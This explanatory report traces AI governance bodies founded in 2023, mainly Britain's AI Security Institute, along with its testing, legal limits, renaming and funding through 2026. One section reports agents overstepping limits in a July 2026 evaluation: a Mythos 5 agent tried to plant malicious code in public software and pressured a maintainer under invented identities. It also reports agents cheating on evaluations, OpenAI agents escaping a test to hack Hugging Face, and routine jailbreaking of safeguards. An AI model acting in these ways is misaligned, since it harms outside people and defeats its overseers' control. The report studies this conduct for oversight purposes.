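# The AI governance institutions created in 2023 and whether political attention to them can last

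## Which AI governance bodies were created in 2023, and why then?

In 2023 governments, international organisations and AI companies set up bodies to deal with the risks of the most capable AI systems. The best known are the British AI Safety Institute, its American counterpart, and a series of international summits that began in November at Bletchley Park in England. A G7 process, a United Nations advisory body, a Chinese diplomatic initiative, an industry association and an international scientific report date from the same months. Political leaders and company executives created nearly all of them by announcement, without legislation. Some observers wondered before the first summit opened whether the interest would outlast it.

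### What alarmed governments

These bodies all focus on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the countries at Bletchley Park agreed that the term covers general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of "today's most advanced models", as well as narrower systems that could cause harm on a similar scale. Models that were at the frontier in 2023 have therefore long since fallen behind it. British ministers admitted in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper of their institute, that people in the field contested the term.

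Few heads of government had paid the subject much attention before OpenAI, an American company, released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, called the release "a Sputnik moment for humanity" in her foreword to the same paper, referring to the Soviet satellite whose launch shocked Washington in 1957. In March 2023 OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4. Within days a nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter calling on every laboratory to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. The letter has gathered 31,810 signatures. No pause followed, but the signers had also asked for new AI regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, outside audits and public money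 for safety research, and governments took up some of these proposals.

The other letter was a single sentence. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, announced in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that leading scientists wanted the risk of extinction from AI treated as a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The letter's force came from its signers, who included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which were building such systems. Leaders from Meta did not sign. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signers.

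Governments had already begun to take up AI before the statement of 30 May. In mid-May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, urged the US Congress to impose new rules, as RTÉ reported. The G7 leaders discussed AI on 20 May. On 24 May Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, met Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), the joint statement issued afterwards, listed "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed. The 30 May statement then made such language respectable for everyone else to use.

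Politicians were reacting to a popular product and to warnings from the people who made it, rather than to a disaster, which is an unusual way for a safety institution to begin. The founders of the AI bodies could point only to what a future model might do, whereas aviation and nuclear regulators can point to past crashes and meltdowns.

### From the first taskforce to the October rush

Britain committed money early, at first largely for economic growth. On 24 April 2023 ministers announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce (a foundation model is a large AI system that people can adapt to many uses). According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the taskforce would spend on infrastructure and on procurement for public services, build a "sovereign" British capability, and work on safety partly so that businesses and the public would trust the technology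 enough to adopt it. In the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, published eight weeks later, ministers named Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair and made safety research a main task for the months before a global summit in the autumn. They promised him the speed and delegated authority of the Vaccine Taskforce, the unit that had bought Britain's Covid vaccines.

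The group then became the Frontier AI Taskforce and, in November, the AI Safety Institute. Its purpose shifted toward safety within its first seven months, and when it became the institute, the work on public-sector uses and national capability stayed in its parent department. The Center for AI Safety wrote in its newsletter *National Institutions for AI Safety* that the group's purpose had always been to evaluate, discuss and mitigate AI risks, but the April announcement does not support that.

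The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, began with different concerns about AI. When its leaders met in Hiroshima in May, their long communiqué covered AI in part of one paragraph ("The World and Japan" Database, 2023). They told ministers to set up a "Hiroshima AI process" on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text or images, and suggested copyright, transparency and disinformation as topics, but not loss of control over AI. On 30 October, the leaders welcomed guiding principles and a code of conduct for companies developing advanced AI, and called on those companies to commit to the code (*Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders*, 2023). The code is voluntary (European Commission, *G7 Leaders' Statement on the Hiroshima AI Process*, 2023).

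In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body meant to support safety research, identify good practice and share information with governments (OpenAI, *Frontier Model Forum*, 2023). They defined a frontier model as one that exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced existing models, which, read literally, excludes every model already on sale. *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members* (Confino, 2023) described the Forum as possibly the first true AI lobby. Both descriptions of the Forum can be right, since a body that sets out good practice for an industry is also well placed to influence how legislators define it.

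On 18 October, President Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative at a forum in Beijing, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). The text, *Global AI Governance Initiative* (Chinese Consulate in Sydney, 2023), calls for countries to put equal emphasis on development and security. China sent it to the UN Secretary-General five days later. The United Nations named its own High-level Advisory Body on AI shortly before the British summit, and on 30 October President Joe Biden signed an executive order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. *After the Summit* (Hawes and Hall, 2023) called the order a major step for a country that had until then done far less than the European Union. The order covered issues ranging from civil rights to the effects of AI on workers. It also required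 companies training the very largest models to report on them to the government, which was the only compulsory measure in this group of initiatives.

The European Union's AI Act, a binding law, has separate origins. Negotiators were close to agreement on it by late 2023, but the European Commission had proposed it in 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

Sunak announced the British institute on 26 October, and the Americans announced their AI Safety Institute in the week of the summit. The US institute would be part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. The two governments agreed to work together from the start. They chose institutes that test models, rather than regulators, because policymakers face what scholars call the Collingridge dilemma: while a technology is new, they know too little about its effects to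 control it well, and by the time they know enough, it is hard to change. The Center for AI Safety presented the new testing bodies as a way to gather that knowledge sooner.

### Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023

About 150 people attended the Bletchley summit, including ministers, company executives, academics and some civil society leaders. Among them were US Vice President Kamala Harris, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and Elon Musk. A Chinese delegation also attended, which was controversial in Britain. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration on the first day, and New Zealand joined them in October 2024.

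The signers, strikingly including both the United States and China, recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through deliberate misuse or loss of control. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. Their commitments were much weaker. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, to develop risk-based policies that would differ from country to country, to support an international research network, and to meet again in 2024. They assigned developers of frontier AI a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encouraged them to be open about their plans. The text sets no penalties, no limits on any model and no deadline except the next meeting.

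On the summit's second day, a smaller group discussed testing. Ten countries, not including China, took part with the European Union and ten companies or company divisions, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) reported an agreement to "state-led testing of the next generation of models before they are released". The participants' own text, published by the UK government as *Safety Testing* (2023), is weaker, saying that governments "plan, depending on their circumstances," to invest in the ability to test and to share results where they can do so safely. According to the chair's summary, companies would support "appropriate" independent evaluation of their next models.

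The UK government presented the AI Safety Institute (AISI) as a move away from companies alone judging whether their models were safe. AISI gave the government a part in that judgement, but companies still decided alone whether to release their models. In the institute's founding paper, the government wrote that AISI was not a regulator, would not certify any system as safe and would not be responsible for release decisions. Its evaluations would depend on access that companies had pledged to give.

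The second promise was a "State of the Science" report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. Bengio would chair it, with an advisory panel of experts from the participating countries and a secretariat provided by Britain. According to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the writers would summarise existing research, make no policy recommendations and publish before the next summit. This narrow scope probably made it easier for governments to agree to the report, because the scientists would not be telling them how to regulate.

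Some participants suggested going much further by turning the voluntary commitments into law, presuming models dangerous until their developers proved them safe, and letting governments test models early in training as well as near release. The chair's summary records these ideas as matters for later summits, to be hosted next by South Korea and then France.

### Four kinds of body

The bodies of 2023 do four different jobs, and they depend on political attention in different ways.

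*National testing bodies* examine models and study how to make them safe. They need staff, computing power and a budget every year, so a finance ministry can cut their funding and weaken them without anyone announcing a closure. *Summits* need almost no permanent staff, but they need a host and leaders willing to travel. *Scientific assessments* need a secretariat and researchers who keep volunteering. *Rule-making or reporting processes* set out what developers should do or disclose, and they matter only as long as companies comply, either voluntarily or because someone forces them to.

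| Body | Kind | Founder | Legal basis | First budget | Task | Present name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute | National testing | Sunak government | Ministerial announcement | £100 million, for the earlier Taskforce | Test advanced models, research safety, share findings | AI Security Institute |
| US AI Safety Institute | National testing | Biden administration | Decision of the Commerce Department, inside NIST | $10 million (March 2024) | Develop tests and safety guidance | CAISSI since autumn 2026; from June 2025 until then CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
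| AI Safety Summit | Summit | UK government | Invitation; non-binding declaration | – | Agree on frontier risks and joint work | Varies with the host |
| "State of the Science" report | Scientific assessment | UK government, with the Bletchley countries | Chair's statement | – | Summarise research without policy advice | International AI Safety Report |
| UN High-level Advisory Body on AI | Assessment and advice | UN Secretary-General | Secretary-General's decision | – | Propose options for international governance | None; it finished its work in 2024 |
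| G7 Hiroshima AI Process | Rules and reporting | G7 leaders | Leaders' communiqué; voluntary code | – | Principles and a code of conduct for developers | Unchanged |
| Global AI Governance Initiative | Rules (principles only) | Chinese government | Presidential announcement | – | Set out China's principles for governing AI | Unchanged |
| Frontier Model Forum | Rules (industry practice) | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Agreement among companies | – | Good practice, safety research, information sharing | Unchanged |

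A dash means the founders gave no figure at the launch. The American figure comes from a weak source, a copy of the Wikipedia article *AI Safety Institute*, which also says that observers found the sum small and that NIST was chronically short of money. Even so, the contrast with Britain is large. Sunak's government promised to maintain the Taskforce's 2024–25 level of funding every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed that much. Ministers called the institute permanent. But *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), a letter to a House of Lords committee, traced its establishment to an announcement by the prime minister a week earlier, and a later prime minister could undo it the same way.

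### What observers expected

Before the summit, the London foreign policy think tank Chatham House published *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023). It expected no international regulatory framework, but thought the meeting could succeed without one if it produced a shared understanding of the risks and started a process that gave weight to countries without AI industries of their own. It would judge the summit by its "momentum beyond the event", and said an offer from another AI power to host the next one would be a good sign. Within a week, South Korea and France had agreed to host future summits. This was a rather easy test to pass, since agreeing to hold another meeting commits a government to little. Chatham House also hoped, more ambitiously, that the British institute might grow into something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate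 Change, the UN body that assesses climate science for governments. Bengio's report took over much of that role, and the institute housed its secretariat.

In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, written for the Institute for Government, a think tank on government, Gill judged the results to be near the upper end of what had seemed plausible two weeks before. But he thought British influence over AI might already have peaked, because the leading companies were mostly American and other countries were taking over the summits. He also doubted that voters would much notice the success. That doubt matters most for the bodies' future, because a prime minister who puts effort into something voters do not see is acting out of conviction or concern for his legacy (Gill suspected the second, at least in part), and his successor does not inherit either motive.

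Hawes and Hall, writing from the University of Southampton in December, were more positive about the summit, though Hall had just joined the UN advisory body and was not a detached observer. They praised the organisers for making the summit more than a passing event, but shared the common complaint that it had left out many groups working on human rights and on harms that AI was already causing. They described the summit as a peak in the policy debate but expected the debate to continue. They also noted that nobody outside government yet knew which part of the state would house the new institute.

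Ministers were aware of the problem. A week after the summit they gave Parliament a written statement, the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), with a section headed "Keeping up momentum". They promised to publish the government's next steps on regulating AI in the UK by the end of the year, but did not do so until February 2024.

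## What does an AI safety institute do, and what can it compel?

An AI safety institute tests models and advises its government, but it can compel almost nothing. Britain's AISI, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, still has no legal right to examine a model or stop its release, and neither has the American institute. Both rely on access that companies grant by agreement and may lawfully refuse.

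### How a test works

The institutes are best known for pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body examines a model before the company releases it. The AI Security Institute (AISI) had begun this work by February 2024. It tests only some models, and it said that in its first year it concentrated on systems likely to match or beat the best general-purpose models then available.

The companies then decide whether to give the testers access. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament on 8 July 2026 that AISI was receiving recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. AISI can get more access than a paying customer. Companies usually sell their models with classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests, but they let AISI switch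 these off so that it can test what a model could do for an attacker who had found a way round them. Other AISI staff test how long the filters withstand attack.

By its first anniversary, the AI Security Institute (AISI) had built sets of tests for cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves), safeguards and effects on society. Its autonomy tests include a benchmark that measures whether an agent can break out of a sandbox, the sealed computing environment in which testers run it. In October 2026, AISI researchers asked whether coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. If agents can do this, a developer gains little by restricting who may use such a tool.

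The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) gives an unusually detailed account of how AISI ran a cyber evaluation that went wrong in July 2026. AISI was comparing a new "cyber range", a simulated network built to resemble a real one, with an existing range, rather than checking a single model before launch. Its staff put seven models through the two ranges in 122 runs, including 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In each run, an agent had to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data, over many steps and without human help. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems. The staff turned off the companies' cyber classifiers and left internet access on so that the agents could download tools as a human attacker would.

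The developer is among the first to learn the results. Narayan has described the purpose as finding weaknesses and fixing them with developers before a system is widely used, Computer Weekly reported. AISI also informs British policymakers and shares findings with allied governments. It publishes a selection of its findings, including spring 2026 evaluations of the cyber abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

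### The July 2026 incident

On 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual traffic leaving one of the test systems. Staff found that an agent running on Mythos 5 had tried to insert malicious code into a publicly used software project, and had invented identities to press a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert, and its investigation found no resulting harm.

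When staff reviewed the 122 runs, they found 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, spread across 10 runs. Nine of those runs used Mythos 5 and one used GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms the Mythos 5 count. None of the 44 runs using the other five models went out of scope. About a fifth of the Mythos 5 runs did. That rate is high, but it should not be applied to ordinary use, because most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort, later agents picked up accounts and material that an earlier one had left behind, and customers do not get the model in this configuration.

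AISI published its account on 4 August, a week after the discovery, with a 35-page technical report. It acknowledged its own part in the incident. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to conclude, wrongly, that it could solve the task only by exceeding its scope. Nobody had told the agents to keep away from real people. AISI had no live monitoring designed for the evaluation, so it was general network monitoring that flagged the unsanctioned behaviour, three days after it began. Staff had earlier judged open internet access an acceptable risk, and admitted that they "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved.

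The AI Security Institute (AISI) was giving agents an open connection to the internet while publishing evidence that they stray from the intended route, so it had reasons to revisit that decision. In April it reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the organisation by name, despite countermeasures. On 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned action, it reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

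In its account of the incidents, AISI lists its own mistakes. That fits poorly with the idea, which the law firm Pinsent Masons says some commentators raised, that the incidents were a stunt to advertise how powerful the developers' new tools were. A fairer reservation is that AISI was judging itself when it wrote in the same account that it had "strong safety practices", though it said it intended to have METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, carry out an independent review. In a letter of 7 September, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) of the House of Commons complained that AISI had not confirmed the committee's July request for a meeting after almost two months.

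AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. According to the institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), by 1 October it had restricted internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs evaluations, and it was resuming most of the work. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped with the changes.

Three weeks later AISI's researchers published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which recreated the evaluation in simulation and examined the model's reasoning to learn why it had behaved as it did. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies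 showed similar problems, though less prominently. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model took the test for a game. This matters for every AI safety institute, since a developer might otherwise dismiss such behaviour for that reason.

### What the tests have found

AISI published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, covering two years of evaluations, in December 2025. It had bypassed the safeguards of every system it tested, though some companies' safeguards were stronger than others', according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025). Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that the time AISI's testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method of defeating a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours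 over several generations of models. Several hours of expert work will deter a casual user more than a determined group. Two months after the report, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so the improvement may not last.

AISI has published most on cyber, where models have improved fast. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated multi-step attacks from beginning to end. AISI also measures the length of the tasks that models can finish unaided. In its narrow set of cyber tasks, that length has been doubling every few months, and the doubling has sped up.

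These measurements are less reliable than they look. AISI found that raising an agent's computing limit changes its measured ability and how fast the most advanced models seem to be improving, so a low score can reflect a tight limit. Cheating can inflate scores, because an agent that finds a shortcut may get credit for a skill it lacks.

In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) compared closed models, which a company runs on its own computers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. It reported that the leading open models it tested, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as frontier closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The gap affects the value of pre-deployment testing because, even if AISI finds a dangerous cyber ability in a closed model and the company adds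 safeguards, defenders may have half a year or less before anyone can download a model of similar ability. Nobody can recall an open model after its release. The comparison covers only cyber tasks, and the gap may differ in biology or other fields.

### Research, grants and advice

Much of AISI's work does not depend on early access to anyone's model. Its more than 100 technical staff study questions including how to keep control of models that may resist it and whether AI systems will become harder to oversee. They also write software for other testers, including Inspect, a free evaluation framework that several other national institutes and independent evaluators have adopted (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). Sharing this tool gives AISI some influence over how others measure risk, even without formal authority.

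AISI also funds outside researchers. In February 2026 its Alignment Project, which supports work on making AI systems behave as people intend, chose its first 60 projects. New partners joined at the same time, bringing the total fund to £27 million. An earlier programme made 20 grants for research on making society more resilient to AI.

Ministers mainly want the institute to provide evidence. In a written answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Narayan told Parliament in December 2025 that AISI's role was to build an evidence base on emerging risks. AISI shares its cyber work with the National Cyber Security Centre. In November 2026, its directors publicly addressed the prime minister in de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

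Since October 2026 AISI has also been moving toward standards. In September, Burnham told the UN General Assembly that Britain would work on principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely and with suitable transparency. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) then listed the technical practices AISI thinks developers most urgently need. AISI hopes developers will help turn these into best practice, which might later lead to formal standards, but it said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements".

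### What the institutes cannot compel

In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether ministers would give AISI binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd replied for the government that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). That approach suits a hospital's diagnostic software fairly well, but it leaves a gap when the danger lies in the general-purpose model itself or arises inside the company before anyone outside has used the model.

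A year later, on 18 November, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), in which MPs called AISI's work "invaluable" but listed ten things missing from Britain's arrangements. The government has no statutory power to demand access to a model or to restrict or halt its deployment. Developers do not have to report incidents, submit safety evidence before release or have their safety claims independently verified. The MPs wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a new model in time, or that a company will act when its own assessment differs from the public one.

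AISI's access to models depends on a foreign government as well as on the companies. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the American government had tested them. An official told Politico this was "Because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model. It was the second time in a month that the company had declined to submit one (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The White House then changed its mind, and AISI regained access after 17 days (The Straits Times, 2026, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, citing the Telegraph). AISI had no legal remedy during that time.

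The American institute has no more legal power than AISI. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the new evaluations it took on in 2026, under the name CAISI, were voluntary, though the administration was also considering mandatory reviews of all new models. The American government can evidently restrict a model when the president wants it to, but that power does not belong to the institute. According to a peer's account in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in Hansard, the official record of Parliament, President Trump gave Anthropic less than 90 minutes to cut off non-US citizens from two models, Mythos and Fable. In July a CNBC report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), described officials deciding which companies could use the newest systems, although a White House official denied that the White House approved releases.

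The European Union has legislated, and its AI Office, which the European Commission set up internally in 2024, oversees general-purpose models under the AI Act. As adopted that year, the Act lets the Commission enforce the rules for developers of these models from 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents and require a developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Office can evaluate a model and require access to it, including its source code. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of the models with the greatest potential for widespread harm must report serious incidents to the Office.

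These powers would fill several of the gaps that the British MPs listed. They do not create a licensing system, because a company can release a model without the Office's approval. The Office evaluates models to check compliance or to investigate serious risks, but the Act does not require a government test of every new model before launch. Legal powers have little effect unless the Office has skilled testers and is willing to confront large companies.

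### Can a tester without powers be a check?

By the autumn of 2026, people in Westminster were asking whether AISI's position was tenable. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, published in The House, a magazine about Parliament, Taylor (2026) asked whether the institute was still fit for purpose. Taylor credited it with keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China as they develop more powerful agents, but said it was "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew.

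Critics of the voluntary system worry that companies can shut the tester out, and the 17 days in September and October showed that this can happen. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who admire AISI's record, conclude that it can no longer take privileged access for granted. Critics also worry that a tester that depends on companies for access will go easy on them. The public evidence for this is weak. AISI published its account of Mythos 5's behaviour within a week. On 28 September, while the White House's request still stood, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. However, outsiders cannot tell what AISI has found and not published.

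The argument for relying on companies' goodwill is that it gives testers earlier and deeper access than a law would. A company facing a legal demand has reason to hand over only what the statute lists and to have its lawyers read every request. Under the voluntary system, AISI has tested models with their classifiers off and has been attacking frontier companies' internal monitors to find weak points. In June 2026 a minister told the Lords that AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release. This is good evidence that voluntary access can be valuable, but it does not show that a legal right would have produced less, and a statute could set a minimum while leaving companies free to offer more. Narayan defends the present system but has not ruled out legislation. His evidence about the models AISI was receiving was eleven weeks old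 when the White House's request became public.

A British law might not have prevented that episode. The committee noted that most of the leading models come from American and Chinese firms, beyond Britain's jurisdiction. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company under contrary instructions from the US government might delay its British launch instead. A legal right to test models would help most when a company was reluctant but its own government did not object.

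AISI can test open-weight models without a developer's permission, because anyone can download them. In July it published a joint assessment with CAISI of one such model, Kimi K3. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, an institute that lost all its privileged access could still study comparable abilities, but only after the public had them.

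## How has the British institute fared under three prime ministers?

AISI depends on the goodwill of ministers as well as companies, and it has kept that goodwill through two changes of prime minister. Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, founded it in November 2023. Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham, both Labour, kept it running and funded it. None of the three established the institute and its duties in an act of Parliament, so a minister alone could end it. Ministers have already renamed it once and reorganised the government departments around it.

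### Sunak's institute

Sunak placed the institute inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and Ian Hogarth, the investor who had chaired the Taskforce, stayed on as chair. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), Leung played a leading role in establishing the institute and building up its technical research. She became its chief technology officer and later also the prime minister's adviser on AI.

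*Spring Budget puts UK on fast-track to becoming science and technology superpower*, the government's announcement for the March 2024 budget, reported on the AI Safety Institute's progress. It also announced £50 million of new money over five years for the Alan Turing Institute, an older body that works on data science and AI. Four months later Sunak lost a general election. The AI Safety Institute was then eight months old, and the incoming government could claim no credit for creating it.

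### From "Safety" to "Security"

Peter Kyle, Starmer's technology secretary, announced the institute's new name, the AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later, he wrote to Chi Onwurah, the MP who chairs the Commons science committee, that the name better reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse (Kyle, 2025). He also thought the change matched what the public expected of such an organisation.

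Kyle said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. He assigned those subjects to other DSIT work, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination by AI systems. He also gave the institute new tasks. A criminal misuse team would study AI-assisted crime with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The institute would also take a leading role in testing open and closed models, wherever they came from.

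People who see the renaming as a retreat can argue that ministers kept the parts of AI safety that suited a growth policy and dropped the rest. The subjects Kyle dropped included bias, which is a harm that AI systems already cause, and critics of the Bletchley summit had complained that it neglected such harms. Kyle did not say that the programmes taking over work on bias would examine frontier models. The timing also fits this reading, because the government had just launched its AI Opportunities Action Plan, a programme for economic growth. In a written statement to the Commons on the same day as the letter, Kyle (2025) began with that plan and presented the control of risks as a condition for its success.

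The other reading is that the institute changed its name to fit work it was already doing. It had built its tests for misuse and autonomous agents before the renaming, and it continued that research afterwards. Kyle also told Onwurah that the danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them, and that Britain must not ignore this. AISI's work on that problem has since grown, most visibly through the £27 million Alignment Project.

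The institute's research record suggests that it adapted, though its remit narrowed. Ministers had founded it to study catastrophic misuse and loss of control, so the renaming did not change its purpose. The renaming did rule out the broader institute that some critics in 2023 would have liked, but it may also have given AISI more reliable supporters. Kyle listed the defence ministry's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre among its partners, and such organisations will probably still want its findings when a technology minister has lost interest.

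### The money

Sunak, Starmer and Burnham all announced money for the institute, but in forms that are hard to compare.

| Decision | Sum | Period | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunak, April 2023: Foundation Model Taskforce | £100 million | None given | – |
| Sunak, November 2023: pledge on later years | The Taskforce's 2024–25 level, with no figure | Every year to the end of the decade, if still needed | – |
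| Starmer: budget for 2025/26 | £66 million | One year | £66 million |
| Starmer, 2025 Spending Review | £240 million | Four years, 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £60 million |
| Burnham, October 2026 Budget | £120 million extra | Announced as a single sum | – |

The clearest figures come from DSIT (2025), which published its research budgets to 2029/30 in October of that year. AISI was to get £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years, a cut of 9 percent followed by a freeze. If inflation runs at 2 percent, £60 million in 2029/30 will buy about as much as £56.5 million in 2026/27. According to a footnote, the money is for maintaining current operations, so Starmer's ministers planned no expansion of AISI while the models it tests improved quickly. Over the same period, they planned to more than double the yearly budget of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA),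 which funds speculative science, from £184 million to £400 million.

The settlement gave AISI a budget until the end of the decade, as Sunak had promised. His pledge included no figure, so whether £60 million a year fully honours it depends on the Taskforce's 2024–25 budget. Still, it is notable that a Labour government committed money so far ahead to a Conservative prime minister's project, and the source of the money may partly explain why. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the £240 million was part of £2 billion for carrying out the AI Opportunities Action Plan, so AISI was funded from the growth programme.

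Burnham's government added to this in its first Budget, ending the standstill in AISI's funding. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised AISI an additional £120 million for testing, research and developing technical standards. The size of the yearly increase depends on how fast AISI may spend the money. Spread evenly over the three financial years from 2027/28, it would raise the yearly budget from £60 million to £100 million. Spread over all four years of the existing settlement, it would raise the yearly budget to £90 million.

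AISI was one of several beneficiaries. Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, counted more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms. The package included £165 million for biosecurity and £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls. AISI already studies how agents escape control, so the two bodies will need to agree who does what. According to HM Treasury, OpenAI and Anthropic will also give a new biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models. AISI tests both companies' models, and at their maximum the credits would exceed AISI's entire increase.

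AISI's funding looks small beside the industry's revenue. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, 2026) put Anthropic's revenue for the quarter at $17 billion. AISI's planned £60 million a year is about $80 million at the rate used in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which converts £120 million to $161 million. Anthropic took in that much roughly every ten and a half hours. A testing institute does not need the income of a company that builds models and serves them to customers, and Anthropic made an operating loss in the quarter. But the gap matters because AISI has to hire from the same small pool of researchers and buy the same computing power.

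### The AI law that never came

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In the King's Speech that July, which sets out a new government's programme, ministers said they would seek such legislation but listed no AI bill. Starmer left office two years later without passing one, and Burnham has not passed one either.

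Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, argues that the case for a law has become much stronger since 2024. The case then relied heavily on what models might one day be able to do, and the best of them could barely search the web without help. By 2026, Anthropic's Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown security vulnerabilities. Ritchie is right that ministers can no longer justify delaying a law by calling the danger hypothetical, but the manifesto's one sentence does not specify what the law should require.

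In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 4 September, Onwurah wrote to Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, on behalf of the Commons science committee to ask what the incident meant for Britain's safety arrangements (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She asked what reporting requirements applied to such incidents, whether he thought them adequate, and how confident the government was that developers tested their models properly before release. She also asked whether the government still considered voluntary commitments sufficient or was considering additional statutory requirements.

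Onwurah's letter also dealt with Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, who had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to remain chair of ARIA. She called this a clear conflict of interest and asked what would stop commercially valuable information from passing between ARIA and Anthropic. Her questions were about ARIA, but AISI also recruits people with the expertise to advise a government on frontier AI, and AI companies want to hire the same people.

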